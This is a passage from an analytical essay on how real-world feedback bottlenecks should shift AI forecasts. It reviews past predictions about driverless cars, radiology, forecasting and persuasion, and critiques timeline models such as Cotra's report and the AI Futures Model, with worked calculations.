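Regulation also explains little of the delay in driverless cars. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes American policy on them as light-touch, with several regulators who could revoke a company's licence. If permission had been the main obstacle, companies would have had safe cars waiting for approval. Instead, Cruise had permission and was running about 400 cars in San Francisco in 2023 before it lost its licence.

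The lack of real-world feedback fits the evidence better. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, said in 2025 that every week or month the company's cars meet a situation that a human driver might meet once in a lifetime. Rare situations like these make testing on real roads slow.

Cost has also held Waymo back. Karpathy said in October 2025 that Waymo had few cars because they were not yet economical. Part of that cost may come from the missing skills, since Waymo still pays people to help the cars remotely. For example, when the software can't determine which lane to take, the car can stop and let a person choose. But Waymo would have to pay for expensive sensors and maintenance even if the software never made a mistake.

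As a rough estimate, feedback bottlenecks probably account for at least half of the 11-year delay. Six years passed between Karpathy's ride and the first cars without safety drivers, and feedback bottlenecks best explain most of that time. Over the next five years, feedback and cost both slowed growth, and Waymo has not published figures that would separate their effects.

Forecasters who took the bottleneck seriously could also get dates wrong. On 1 January 2018, Brooks predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up point and destination, even within a restricted area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. When grading his predictions each January, including in 2026, Brooks has stressed that remote staff still help the cars. He argues that in 2018 "self-driving" meant a car that needed no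 such help.

Brooks's date was about eight years too late if remote help is allowed, but his prediction still stands if it isn't. By the same San Francisco standard, Ford's date was three years too early, and it was further off if the service also had to reach the high volumes Ford promised. Driverless cars are therefore good evidence that feedback bottlenecks can delay a technology by years, but they are also a reason not to add decades to forecasts.

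### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He predicted that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, according to Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction.

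Hinton made a claim about how well software would read scans and gave advice about careers in radiology. The number of radiologists is evidence only about the advice. An American medical student who ignored him in 2016 would have finished training in about 2025, by which time the Mayo Clinic had many more radiologists. But software could have become better than people at reading many kinds of scan in those years without putting any radiologists out of work.

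Lack of feedback does cause trouble in medical AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it used information that hospitals would not have when they needed the prediction.

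The failure became known only after hospitals used the tool, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But an engineer could have found the fault beforehand by checking when each piece of data was recorded.

Regulation and caution also slow medical AI. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, in areas such as insurance and criminal justice. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. The Mayo Clinic, however, adopted hundreds of models and still hired more radiologists, so reluctance to use AI cannot explain why the jobs survived there.

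Growing demand explains more. The number of radiologists a hospital needs is its workload divided by the work each radiologist can do. If, for illustration, AI made each radiologist 20 percent more productive, the clinic's 55 percent larger staff could handle 1.55 × 1.2 = 1.86 times the work. Even with no gain in productivity, it could handle 55 percent more. Radiologists also do work other than reading scans, such as advising other doctors and carrying out some procedures.

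Narayanan notes in his slides that radiology is projected to grow even though nobody has pointed to a specific ability that AI lacks. If that is right, the case is mainly a warning against predicting job losses from AI's abilities alone, and has little to do with how quickly AI can learn from real scans. One famous hospital also may not be typical.

### Predictions that came too late

The Forecasting Research Institute has found forecasts that erred in the other direction, by underestimating AI progress. Its experts expected AI to score 14 percent on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, but AI reached 33 percent. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

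AI systems can practise such problems in the laboratory, where there is almost no feedback bottleneck. The experts underestimated progress on these problems, but that does not show whether they are also too pessimistic about skills that AI has to learn on the job.

The error should still change some forecasts. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to take four years to reach a certain level on tests and another six to become useful in hospitals. If it reaches that level in two years, she should move her final date two years earlier, but keep the six-year estimate for the second step unless she also has evidence about hospitals.

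Sceptics of fast progress have made similar errors. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, extended METR's trend for software tasks and predicted a time horizon of 16 hours at 50 percent success and three hours at 80 percent by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had reached both levels by May 2026, so the predicted date was at least seven months too late, though this again concerns only test performance.

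Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines contained a larger error. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, whereas later estimates put the rate at around 200 percent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Her figure came mainly from measurements on an image-recognition task where researchers had already made the easy improvements. Progress was much faster on harder problems. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she was least sure of. Her error provides little evidence about effective horizon length, the part of the model that concerns feedback.

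### Forecasting against trained teams

Narayanan and Kapoor made two concrete predictions about the limits of AI. One was that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They particularly had in mind teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools, and they gave no date.

They did not base this on slow feedback. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible, because the events themselves are partly random, and that trained people are already close to the limit. Their reasoning is easiest to follow with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, her expected score is

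$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

Nobody can reduce the first term. For an event with a true probability of 80 percent, even a perfect forecaster averages 0.16. Someone who says 70 percent averages 0.17, so a ten-point error adds only 0.01. If trained people usually make errors of that size, AI can beat them only slightly.

Nobody knows whether they are that close to the limit. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares sport with the mostly geopolitical questions on Metaculus. In sport, prediction markets improve on a 50 percent guess by 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus, the site's Pro Forecasters, chosen for their skill, improve on the base rate by 0.13. If that base rate is also a 50 percent guess, which scores 0.25, the Pros score about 0.12. Part of that 0.12 comes from chance and part from ignorance that a better forecaster could remove, but the scores alone don't show how large each part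 is.

AI systems have recently caught up with strong human forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and about two thousand dollars on it. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reported in July that Metaculus users gave a bot a 15 percent chance of winning. Events with a 15 percent chance happen about one time in seven, so one result doesn't show that the users were badly wrong.

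The Cup is a poor test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim as worded. People entered as individuals and were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Some questions were about geopolitics, but others were about the price of oil or the spread of a virus. The scoring also rewarded forecasts that stayed close to the truth for longest, which helps a bot that can update all day. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) warns that Cup results are not strict head-to-head comparisons. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, and in 2025 he thought AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

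A Cup also has too few questions to separate close competitors. Take the two forecasters above, one who always gives the true 80 percent and one who always says 70. The difference between their scores averages 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.08. For the better forecaster's lead to reach two standard errors, they would need about

$$\left(\frac{2 \times 0.08}{0.01}\right)^2 = 256$$

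independent questions. A Cup has about 50.

Rankings can also mislead because they depend on which entrants are counted. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup. That put it in the top 3 percent of 1,130 human entrants, but in the bottom half of the 54 who answered most of the questions.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a much closer test of the prediction, in which Metaculus compared a team of ten Pro Forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The Pros led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. Pros still took the top four individual places. The team result also depended heavily on the choice of bots, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12 points.

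The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, similarly found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

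Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems may be copying prediction-market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system that repeats the market price has not outperformed the people whose bets set it. In a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, an AI only matched the market. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objection applies to any test that lets the AI see market prices.

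The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* claimed in 2026 that the prediction that AI would not go meaningfully beyond trained people was already failing. It cited results in which AI was still about 20 percent behind superforecasters and an extrapolation that put parity in mid-2027. That evidence could not refute the prediction. However, the extrapolation was too slow, since the institute reported probable parity about a year before that date.

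The prediction therefore still holds as written, but only narrowly. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI could pass the Pros by mid-2027. The prediction gave no dates, but Alexander has since supplied some that make it possible to score. He expects to have a good idea by mid-2027 whether AI is levelling off near the best people or moving past them, and a decisive answer a year later.

A critic may also object to the phrase "simple automated tools". Human forecasters already use AI for research, and a team using the latest models would improve whenever the models did. To keep the test fair, researchers would have to set in advance which tools the forecasters may use.

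Forecasting also shows how developers can get around slow feedback, although Narayanan and Kapoor did not rely on this point there. A forecaster normally has to wait months to learn whether she was right, but developers can avoid much of that wait by testing a bot on past events. Hindustan Times describes how they give the bot only the information available before an event, let it predict the result, change its instructions and try again. They can repeat this as often as they like because the bot does not remember the earlier attempts.

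This method should work less well for running a firm. An election result stays the same whatever a bot predicts afterwards, but a firm's customers and rivals would have reacted to a different decision, and the records don't show how. The Cup also covers only four months. Yann Riviere, who works at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, though nobody has tested this properly.

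Forecasts made by AI could matter economically even if they never become more accurate than a good human team's. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while Alexander got one from an AI system in five minutes for $8.

### Persuading people against their own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They stressed the part about self-interest. They had already dismissed tests in which an AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway.

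*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The human persuaders were trained, so the study tests that part of the prediction well. But people risk nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in advance why donations do not count.

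The study weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction. They thought trained people were near the limit in both persuasion and forecasting. If AI can raise almost three times as much as professionals, the professionals were far from the limit in fundraising. Narayanan and Kapoor would need another reason to expect a limit when a request would harm the listener, such as people becoming more suspicious when they have something to lose.

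*AI is Not Normal Technology* also cites suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots. These deaths are terrible, but the cases provide no comparison between AI and a trained human, so they can't show whether the prediction is correct.

A direct test would compare AI with experienced salespeople at talking volunteers into a choice that leaves them worse off. Researchers could do this with small sums, for example by offering a choice between £5 and a lottery ticket worth £3 on average, but it would be unethical to do it with someone's savings. Evidence about high stakes may therefore come mostly from fraud cases, after the harm has happened.

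### *AI 2027* and Anthropic's date

*AI 2027* made enough concrete predictions for its authors to grade them. In early 2026 they estimated that quantitative measures had advanced in 2025 at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario. They averaged the 15 predictions by category so that computing power, the subject of seven of them, would not dominate the result. A simple average gave 75 percent. They later revised their overall estimate to "more like 75%". They judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

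One can use the grade to shift the scenario's dates. The scenario came out in April 2025 and described an intelligence explosion lasting from the start to the end of 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, those 21 and 33 months become 32 and 51, so the explosion would run from about the end of 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and with that adjustment the 65 percent pace gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

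The grade combines benchmark scores, computing power and other quantities that can fall behind for different reasons, so the slower pace does not measure the effect of feedback bottlenecks. The scenario also included a feedback problem of its own, predicting that by mid-2025 AI assistants would be able to order food or add up expenses but would struggle to attract many users, and that agents would be unreliable in practice. The authors judged both predictions broadly correct. A forecaster can therefore expect both unreliable products and fast progress inside AI companies.

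The authors scored their own predictions, and some of their qualitative judgements are generous or hard to check. But they published each quantitative prediction with its result, so others can repeat that part of the scoring.

Anthropic's prediction is still open. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected the "powerful AI" described in Amodei's essay in late 2026 or early 2027. To make this checkable, Redwood Research specified that the AI would be able to automate virtually all AI research, virtually all the remote scientific work of a typical company or laboratory in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously had none of these abilities by the start of July 2027, the prediction would clearly have failed.

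The analysis gave the prediction a 6 percent chance of coming true and assumed that Anthropic, which had not given a number, meant about 50 percent. On those figures, failure would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, because its probability was 94 percent under that estimate and 50 percent under Anthropic's. Failure would shift the odds towards the lower estimate by a factor of 94/50, or about 1.9, whereas success would shift them towards Anthropic's by a factor of 50/6, or about 8.3.

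The earlier evidence is mixed. Amodei expected AI to write 90 percent of code by September 2025 and perhaps essentially all of it by March 2026. Anthropic reported AI writing a little over 80 percent of the company's merged code in May 2026, so his prediction was too early even there.

Redwood Research also worked out that, to meet Anthropic's date, research engineers would need to work about 1.8 times as fast with AI in March 2026, almost three times as fast in June and five times as fast in September. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in the spring would be ahead of that schedule, but it is probably an overestimate. In August, Anthropic's index still showed no fully automated research.

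If the deadline passes without powerful AI, a sceptic should consider causes other than the real-world feedback bottleneck, such as limited computing power, safety pauses or a date that was too ambitious from the start. The best evidence of the cause would be a record of which tasks the company's systems still failed at, and whether practice inside the company was fixing those failures.

### Biases in the record

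The record contains few independent cases. Ford, General Motors and Tesla do not count as three independent cases, because they faced the same problem on the same kind of road. Suppose strong feedback bottlenecks make it 80 percent likely that a safety-critical use of AI arrives years after its promised date, while corporate optimism alone makes it 50 percent likely. One late arrival multiplies the odds in favour of strong bottlenecks by 1.6. Two independent late arrivals multiply them by about 2.6, which would move someone from even odds to a probability of 72 percent.

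Vague claims are also hard to score. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call their worldview almost tautological and present it as an account of causes that doesn't commit to particular effects. Such an account can be useful, but almost any slow year will seem to confirm it, and a fast year can be explained as progress in methods that has not yet reached the economy. Their two predictions about forecasting and persuasion are valuable because they could turn out to be wrong.

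People also remember predictions selectively. Hinton's remark is famous partly because it failed so visibly, and sceptics cite it more often than they cite experts who underestimated how well AI would program. A fairer record would start with predictions collected before the results were known, as Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute do. Even these collections favour questions with clear answers, so they contain more forecasts about test scores than about whether AI can manage a difficult client.

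The hardest bias to correct arises because a bottleneck can hold for years and then fail. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of David Levy, a chess master who bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet, and in 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov, the world champion, would beat IBM's Deep Blue six games to none. Kasparov won four points to two, then lost the rematch in 1997.

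Counting correct predictions can give a high score to a forecaster who never foresees a bottleneck's failure. Suppose a bottleneck fails in its tenth year. A sceptic who predicts every January that it will hold for another year is right nine times out of ten, and an optimist who predicts every January that it will fail that year is wrong nine times. The sceptic has the better record but missed the year it failed. If the sceptic had predicted at the start that it would last 30 years and the optimist three, the sceptic would have been wrong by 20 years and the optimist by seven.

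A forecaster can reduce this bias by checking whether the cause of the bottleneck is still present, instead of counting how long the bottleneck has lasted. For driverless cars, she could track how often a car needs human help and how many kilometres it drives between serious errors. If both improve steadily, the bottleneck is weakening even while the fleet remains small.

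## Turning a bottleneck into years on a forecast

Past predictions show that slow feedback can delay a technology by years, but a forecaster still has to decide how many years to add. Some forecasters have expressed the delay as extra computing power for training, and others as extra months between when a system masters a benchmark and when it can do the real job. For skills that a system can learn only in use, a forecaster can also count the rounds of deployment the system needs.

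### Feedback as a multiplier on training

Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain and when developers could afford it. Its median date was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which compares several ways of forecasting AI.

Cotra's estimate accounted for feedback through the effective horizon length, which is how much experience a system needs, on average, before one can tell whether a small change to it helped. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback after each word, so its effective horizon length is about a second. A game-playing system whose only feedback is who won gets none until the game ends. The effective horizon can be shorter than the task if useful feedback arrives along the way, or longer if luck affects the result so much that one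 attempt reveals little.

In simplified form, the calculation is

$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times N,$$

where *F* is the computation needed to process one second of experience, *H* is the effective horizon length in seconds, and *N* is the number of pieces of feedback that training requires. If *F* and *N* stay the same, raising *H* from one second to one hour multiplies training compute by 3,600. If the computing power available for training grows 5 times a year, developers need ln 3,600 / ln 5, or about 5.1 years, to make up the difference.

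Cotra spread her probability over horizon lengths from seconds to years. The table shows how much delay different horizon lengths add, compared with one second. The last column also includes improvements in algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, in line with the later estimates rather than Cotra's own, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year.

| Effective horizon length | Multiplier on training compute | Delay at 5 times a year | Delay at 15 times a year |
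|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 60 | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| One hour | 3,600 | 5.1 years | 3.0 years |
| One working month (160 hours) | 576,000 | 8.2 years | 4.9 years |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.2 million | 9.8 years | 5.8 years |

This formula includes the expense of slow feedback but not the time spent waiting for it. The delays in the table are therefore minimums for skills that a system has to learn on the job.

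AI systems can now do much longer tasks than in 2020, and the high values of *H* look wrong for software. Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tasks. If a model could learn 16-hour tasks only from feedback at the end of each one, training would take 57,600 times as much computing power as with feedback every second. AI companies instead train models mostly on text, where every word provides feedback, and then on tasks that a program can check. This training evidently carries over to long software tasks.

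The growth of time horizons is weaker evidence on this point than how companies train their models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes, and Mythos Preview reached about four hours in spring 2026. Time horizons therefore grew roughly 16-fold in a little over a year, while effective compute grew by a similar factor. So the trend alone is compatible with longer tasks needing proportionally more training.

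*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the research for *AI 2027*, considers a similar possibility. Time horizons might grow more and more slowly if each increase in task length required a lot of training on tasks of that length. The forecast gives a 10 percent chance that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent longer than the last. It gives a 40 to 45 percent chance that each doubling takes 10 percent less time, because a system that can do a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month project.

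Cotra's assumption remains largely untested for work whose results arrive late, such as running a firm. Her late median doesn't show that she overestimated the horizon length, because other inputs could also have made it late. Tom Davidson later built a model that set the training requirement by the same method, and his settings put AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, updating only the data on computing power and algorithms gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier.

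### The gaps in AI 2027's forecast

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic worked with professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch to estimate the feedback delay directly in months. They were predicting when AI would reach the level of a superhuman coder, which is a higher standard than the automated coder. To meet it, an AI company would have to be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5 percent of its computing power. Each agent would have to do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

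Their preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks made by METR in which an agent can check its score at any time. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on five of the seven tasks, given eight hours for each. They then listed what such a system still couldn't do and estimated how long each gap would take to cross. The table gives their median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

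| Gap | What the system must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that affect one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
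| Specialisation | Do the exact projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything the forecasters had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the system has to reach them in order and the total time is the sum of the gaps between them. The gap for working without outside feedback makes up about 14 percent of the sum of Lifland's medians, 9 percent of Jurkovic's and 25 percent of FutureSearch's. The forecasters were very unsure about this gap, with 80 percent intervals of 0.8 to 45 months for Lifland, 0.5 to 18 for Jurkovic and 1.7 to 58 for FutureSearch.

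Lifland started with a technique called best-of-K, in which an agent makes several attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, so it works only when attempts can be scored. He guessed that an agent would need 1 to 18 months of extra progress to do as well without best-of-K. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 to account for tasks that are very hard to evaluate. He then kept only 10 to 50 percent of the result, because a system that had learned to do huge coding projects would have made most of this progress already. He asked an AI model, o3-mini, to combine the three ranges, and it gave roughly 0.8 to 45 months. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of his ranges gives about four months, a little below his median of six.

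Jurkovic's median of three months is harder to reconcile with his evidence. He estimated that best-of-K was worth 4 to 8 months of progress on RE-Bench and covered about a third of the feedback gap, so the whole gap would be 12 to 24 months. He expected earlier progress to have closed half of it, which leaves 6 to 12 months. He also looked at METR's "messier" tasks, which tend to offer less feedback, and AI lagged by about 15 months on those under an hour and 7 months on longer ones. He thought that training on easily checked tasks might generalise well, which would shorten the gap, but most of his figures are above three months.

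FutureSearch's forecasters were the most pessimistic. They noted that AI agents checked their RE-Bench scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked theirs 3.4 times. The forecasters expected later systems to depend less on the score, however. They also pointed out that an engineer without clear instructions has to work out what dozens of people in the company want, and that those people change their minds.

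All these estimates cover only the feedback from tests and clear instructions that someone supplies with a software project. They don't include the time a system might need to learn from customers or patients, so Lifland's six months shouldn't be used as the feedback delay for AI that can do every occupation.

The calendar delay is also shorter than the table suggests, because the forecasters expected AI to speed up its own development. In Lifland's version, algorithmic progress would be about 1.9 times as fast as in 2024 by the halfway point. He attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. At that point, a gap that would take six months to close at the 2024 pace would take a little over four.

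The same forecast also accounts for missing feedback in a simpler way, by setting a higher target. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to complete real tasks that take a person about six months. METR's tasks leave out some difficulties of real work, and he guessed that poor feedback was the most important of them. He therefore required a time horizon of ten years on an extended version of METR's tests. Going from six months to ten years takes 4.3 doublings, which adds about 19 months at his estimate of 4.5 months per doubling, ignoring any speed-up. Only part of this is due to feedback, because he also raised the target because METR's human testers were not the best experts and did not know the projects well.

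### What the critics found

The most detailed criticism of these methods came from a physicist who writes as titotal. He objected that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, because the forecasters had fitted a curve to past scores but their simulation used their own estimates of when AI would master the benchmark. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and his colleagues basically agreed that the step had little point and said they had been short of time, but they defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement.

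Titotal also found that the simulation did not match the forecasters' views of how much AI had sped up research in the past. The cause was a programming error. At the halfway point, the code made algorithmic progress about 3.1 times as fast as in 2024, instead of the 1.9 times Lifland had intended, so a six-month gap took three months instead of four. In the simpler method, fixing this error made the median forecast date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

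The largest argument was about the same method. Titotal objected to the accelerating trend because, if every doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, time horizons become infinite on a fixed date. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that date is 45 months away, however short the initial time horizon is. The AI Futures Project replied that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition. The forecasters now think they should have given the accelerating trend more weight, though they admit their original arguments for it were underdeveloped.

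Another critic saw no particular reason to accept this list of gaps, and argued that forecasters usually discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. He added that some work, such as judgement that depends on context, is hard to turn into a benchmark. Lifland replied that with earlier benchmarks it had generally been clearer that solving them would fall far short of the final goal, but he agreed that forecasters should remember such failures. The last row of the table allows 5.5 months for unknown gaps, though nobody can know whether that is enough.

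Titotal's broadest complaint was that people should not base important decisions on a model without strong theoretical or empirical support. The forecasters replied that the alternative is intuition alone, and that intuition combined with a model works better. This is a fair reason to build models, but it doesn't make the feedback estimate more accurate. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that no existing benchmark could show when AI had crossed each gap. Researchers could check the estimate by recording when models first succeed at projects that come with tests, and how many months later they succeed at equally long projects without them.

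Corrections prompted by two reviewers, titotal and Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller fixes, moved Lifland's median in the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent. None of the change came from a new estimate of the feedback gap.

### From a list of gaps to one model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single three-stage model. The first stage ends with the automated coder. In the second, AI improves at research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from their results, until it matches the best human researcher. The third stage is the intelligence explosion.

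The first stage still relies mainly on METR's time horizons. The forecasters choose the time horizon an automated coder would need, then estimate the effective compute required to reach it. They let progress speed up as AI helps with research, and slow down as companies find it harder to add chips and staff.

The model no longer has a separate estimate for working without feedback. A forecaster can account for missing feedback by requiring a longer time horizon or by adding one general gap, which the AI Futures Project does not break down into parts. This avoids seven separate guesses but makes it harder to see how much of a forecast depends on feedback.

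With median settings, the new model moved the forecast for a superhuman coder from January 2027, under the old time-horizon method, to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller boost from AI research before the superhuman coder arrives. It attributes about one year each to new estimates of the trend, slower growth in chips and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments need. This last adjustment is the project's most direct estimate of an experiment bottleneck, but it applies only to coding AI and depends on the model's other settings.

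Lifland allowed for a learning bottleneck after running the model, when he moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. He did this partly because of possible data shortages, which the model does not treat separately, and partly to allow for unknown errors in the model. He did not state how much of the shift of about a year and a half was due to the learning bottleneck.

Kokotajlo was less worried about data. He named continual learning and learning from few examples as the two most plausible limits on today's AI, but he was not sure that automating AI research required either. He thought companies might make up for inefficient learning by collecting experience from all their deployed agents.

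The choice of trend can change a forecast far more than adding a year or two for data. Kokotajlo found that replacing the accelerating trend with a steady one delayed the forecast date for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. A steady trend with the faster doubling time of recent years gave 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that changing the one that controls this acceleration could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The alternative METR published has eight parameters.

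The August 2026 revision of the AI Futures Model reduced this problem by adding two other ways to estimate when coding will be automated. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. In the simplest version,

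$$\text{months remaining} = d \times \log_2 \frac{U_{\text{target}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1},$$

where *U* is the uplift and *d* is the doubling time of the amount above 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. These give 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait would be about 44 months.

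Uplift is a better starting point than test scores for a forecast that includes feedback, because it measures how much AI helps with real projects. When an agent misunderstands a vague request or produces code that an engineer has to fix, uplift is lower. Extrapolating uplift therefore already accounts for these problems, as long as they keep shrinking at the same rate. Halstead warned that they might not. If AI's judgement or trustworthiness improves more slowly than its technical skill, uplift could level off before it reaches the target.

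The revision also counts the time needed to train a new model before a company can benefit from better algorithms, which makes a very fast intelligence explosion less likely. Halstead went further by allowing for unknown steps that must happen in sequence. In a random quarter of his simulations, he required at least six months between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. This method let him estimate how likely such a bottleneck is without deciding whether it exists.

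### Counting rounds of deployment

Neither Cotra's multiplier nor the AI Futures Model estimates how long a system would take to learn a job by doing it. For this, a forecaster can count rounds. In each round, a developer releases a version, waits for the results, retrains the system and releases the next version. The delay is

$$\text{delay} = (n - s) \times L,$$

where *n* is the number of rounds the system would need if it started without any relevant skill, *s* is the number that transfer from other training saves, and *L* is the length of a round.

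Here is an invented example. A forecaster wants to know when AI will match professionals in every non-physical occupation, and she thinks farm management will be the last. An AI farm manager has to decide when to plant, spray and harvest. To match a good human manager, it must cause an avoidable crop failure in no more than one field in 10,000. Each round of feedback takes a year because the developer has to wait for the harvest.

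Suppose each round takes a year and halves the failure rate. A system with no relevant training would ruin 80 percent of its fields in the first year and need 13 rounds to reach the target of 0.01 percent, because 0.8 divided by 2¹³ is just under 0.0001. Training on textbooks, weather records and simulated farms lowers the initial failure rate to 10 percent. That is one eighth of 80 percent, so transfer saves three rounds. The delay is (13 − 3) × 1 year, or ten years.

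A developer with farms in the northern and southern hemispheres could see two harvests a year, which would cut the delay from ten years to five. If each round reduced failures tenfold instead of halving them, the system would need only three rounds after the laboratory training. More farms would reveal rare failures sooner and might make the rounds more useful, but each round would still require waiting for a harvest.

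For a task like Cursor's edit suggestions, where a round took about two hours, ten rounds would take less than a day. Rounds therefore add almost no time to a forecast for such tasks, even if the system needs many.

The least certain number is usually how much each round improves the product. A forecaster can estimate it from earlier versions of the same product, if the company publishes its failure rates. She should also check whether the improvement is slowing down, since the first rounds tend to fix the most common mistakes.

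### A worked forecast

The forecaster must now combine the ten-year delay with her other beliefs. Suppose the table shows the chances she would give if AI could learn farm management without waiting for harvests. In the last column, every date is ten years later.

| Chance that AI has reached the milestone | Without a bottleneck | With ten yearly rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| 25% | 2029 | 2039 |
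| 50% | 2031 | 2041 |
| 75% | 2035 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2042 | 2052 |

She isn't sure that the bottleneck is real. A better simulator or a more efficient way of learning might make the ten rounds unnecessary. Let *w* be the probability she gives to the bottleneck. Her chance that AI reaches the milestone by year *t* is then

$$P(t) = (1 - w) \times P_{\text{without}}(t) + w \times P_{\text{with}}(t).$$

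For example, a straight line between the 2035 and 2042 figures gives an 81 percent chance by 2038 without the bottleneck. The same method, applied to the 2037 and 2039 figures, gives 17.5 percent with it. With a weight of 0.5, her overall chance is the average of the two, just under 50 percent, so her median is close to 2038. The next table gives the results for other weights, calculated the same way.

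| Weight on the bottleneck | Chance by 2031 | Chance by 2035 | Chance by 2041 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 88% | 2031 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 60% | 80% | 2033 |
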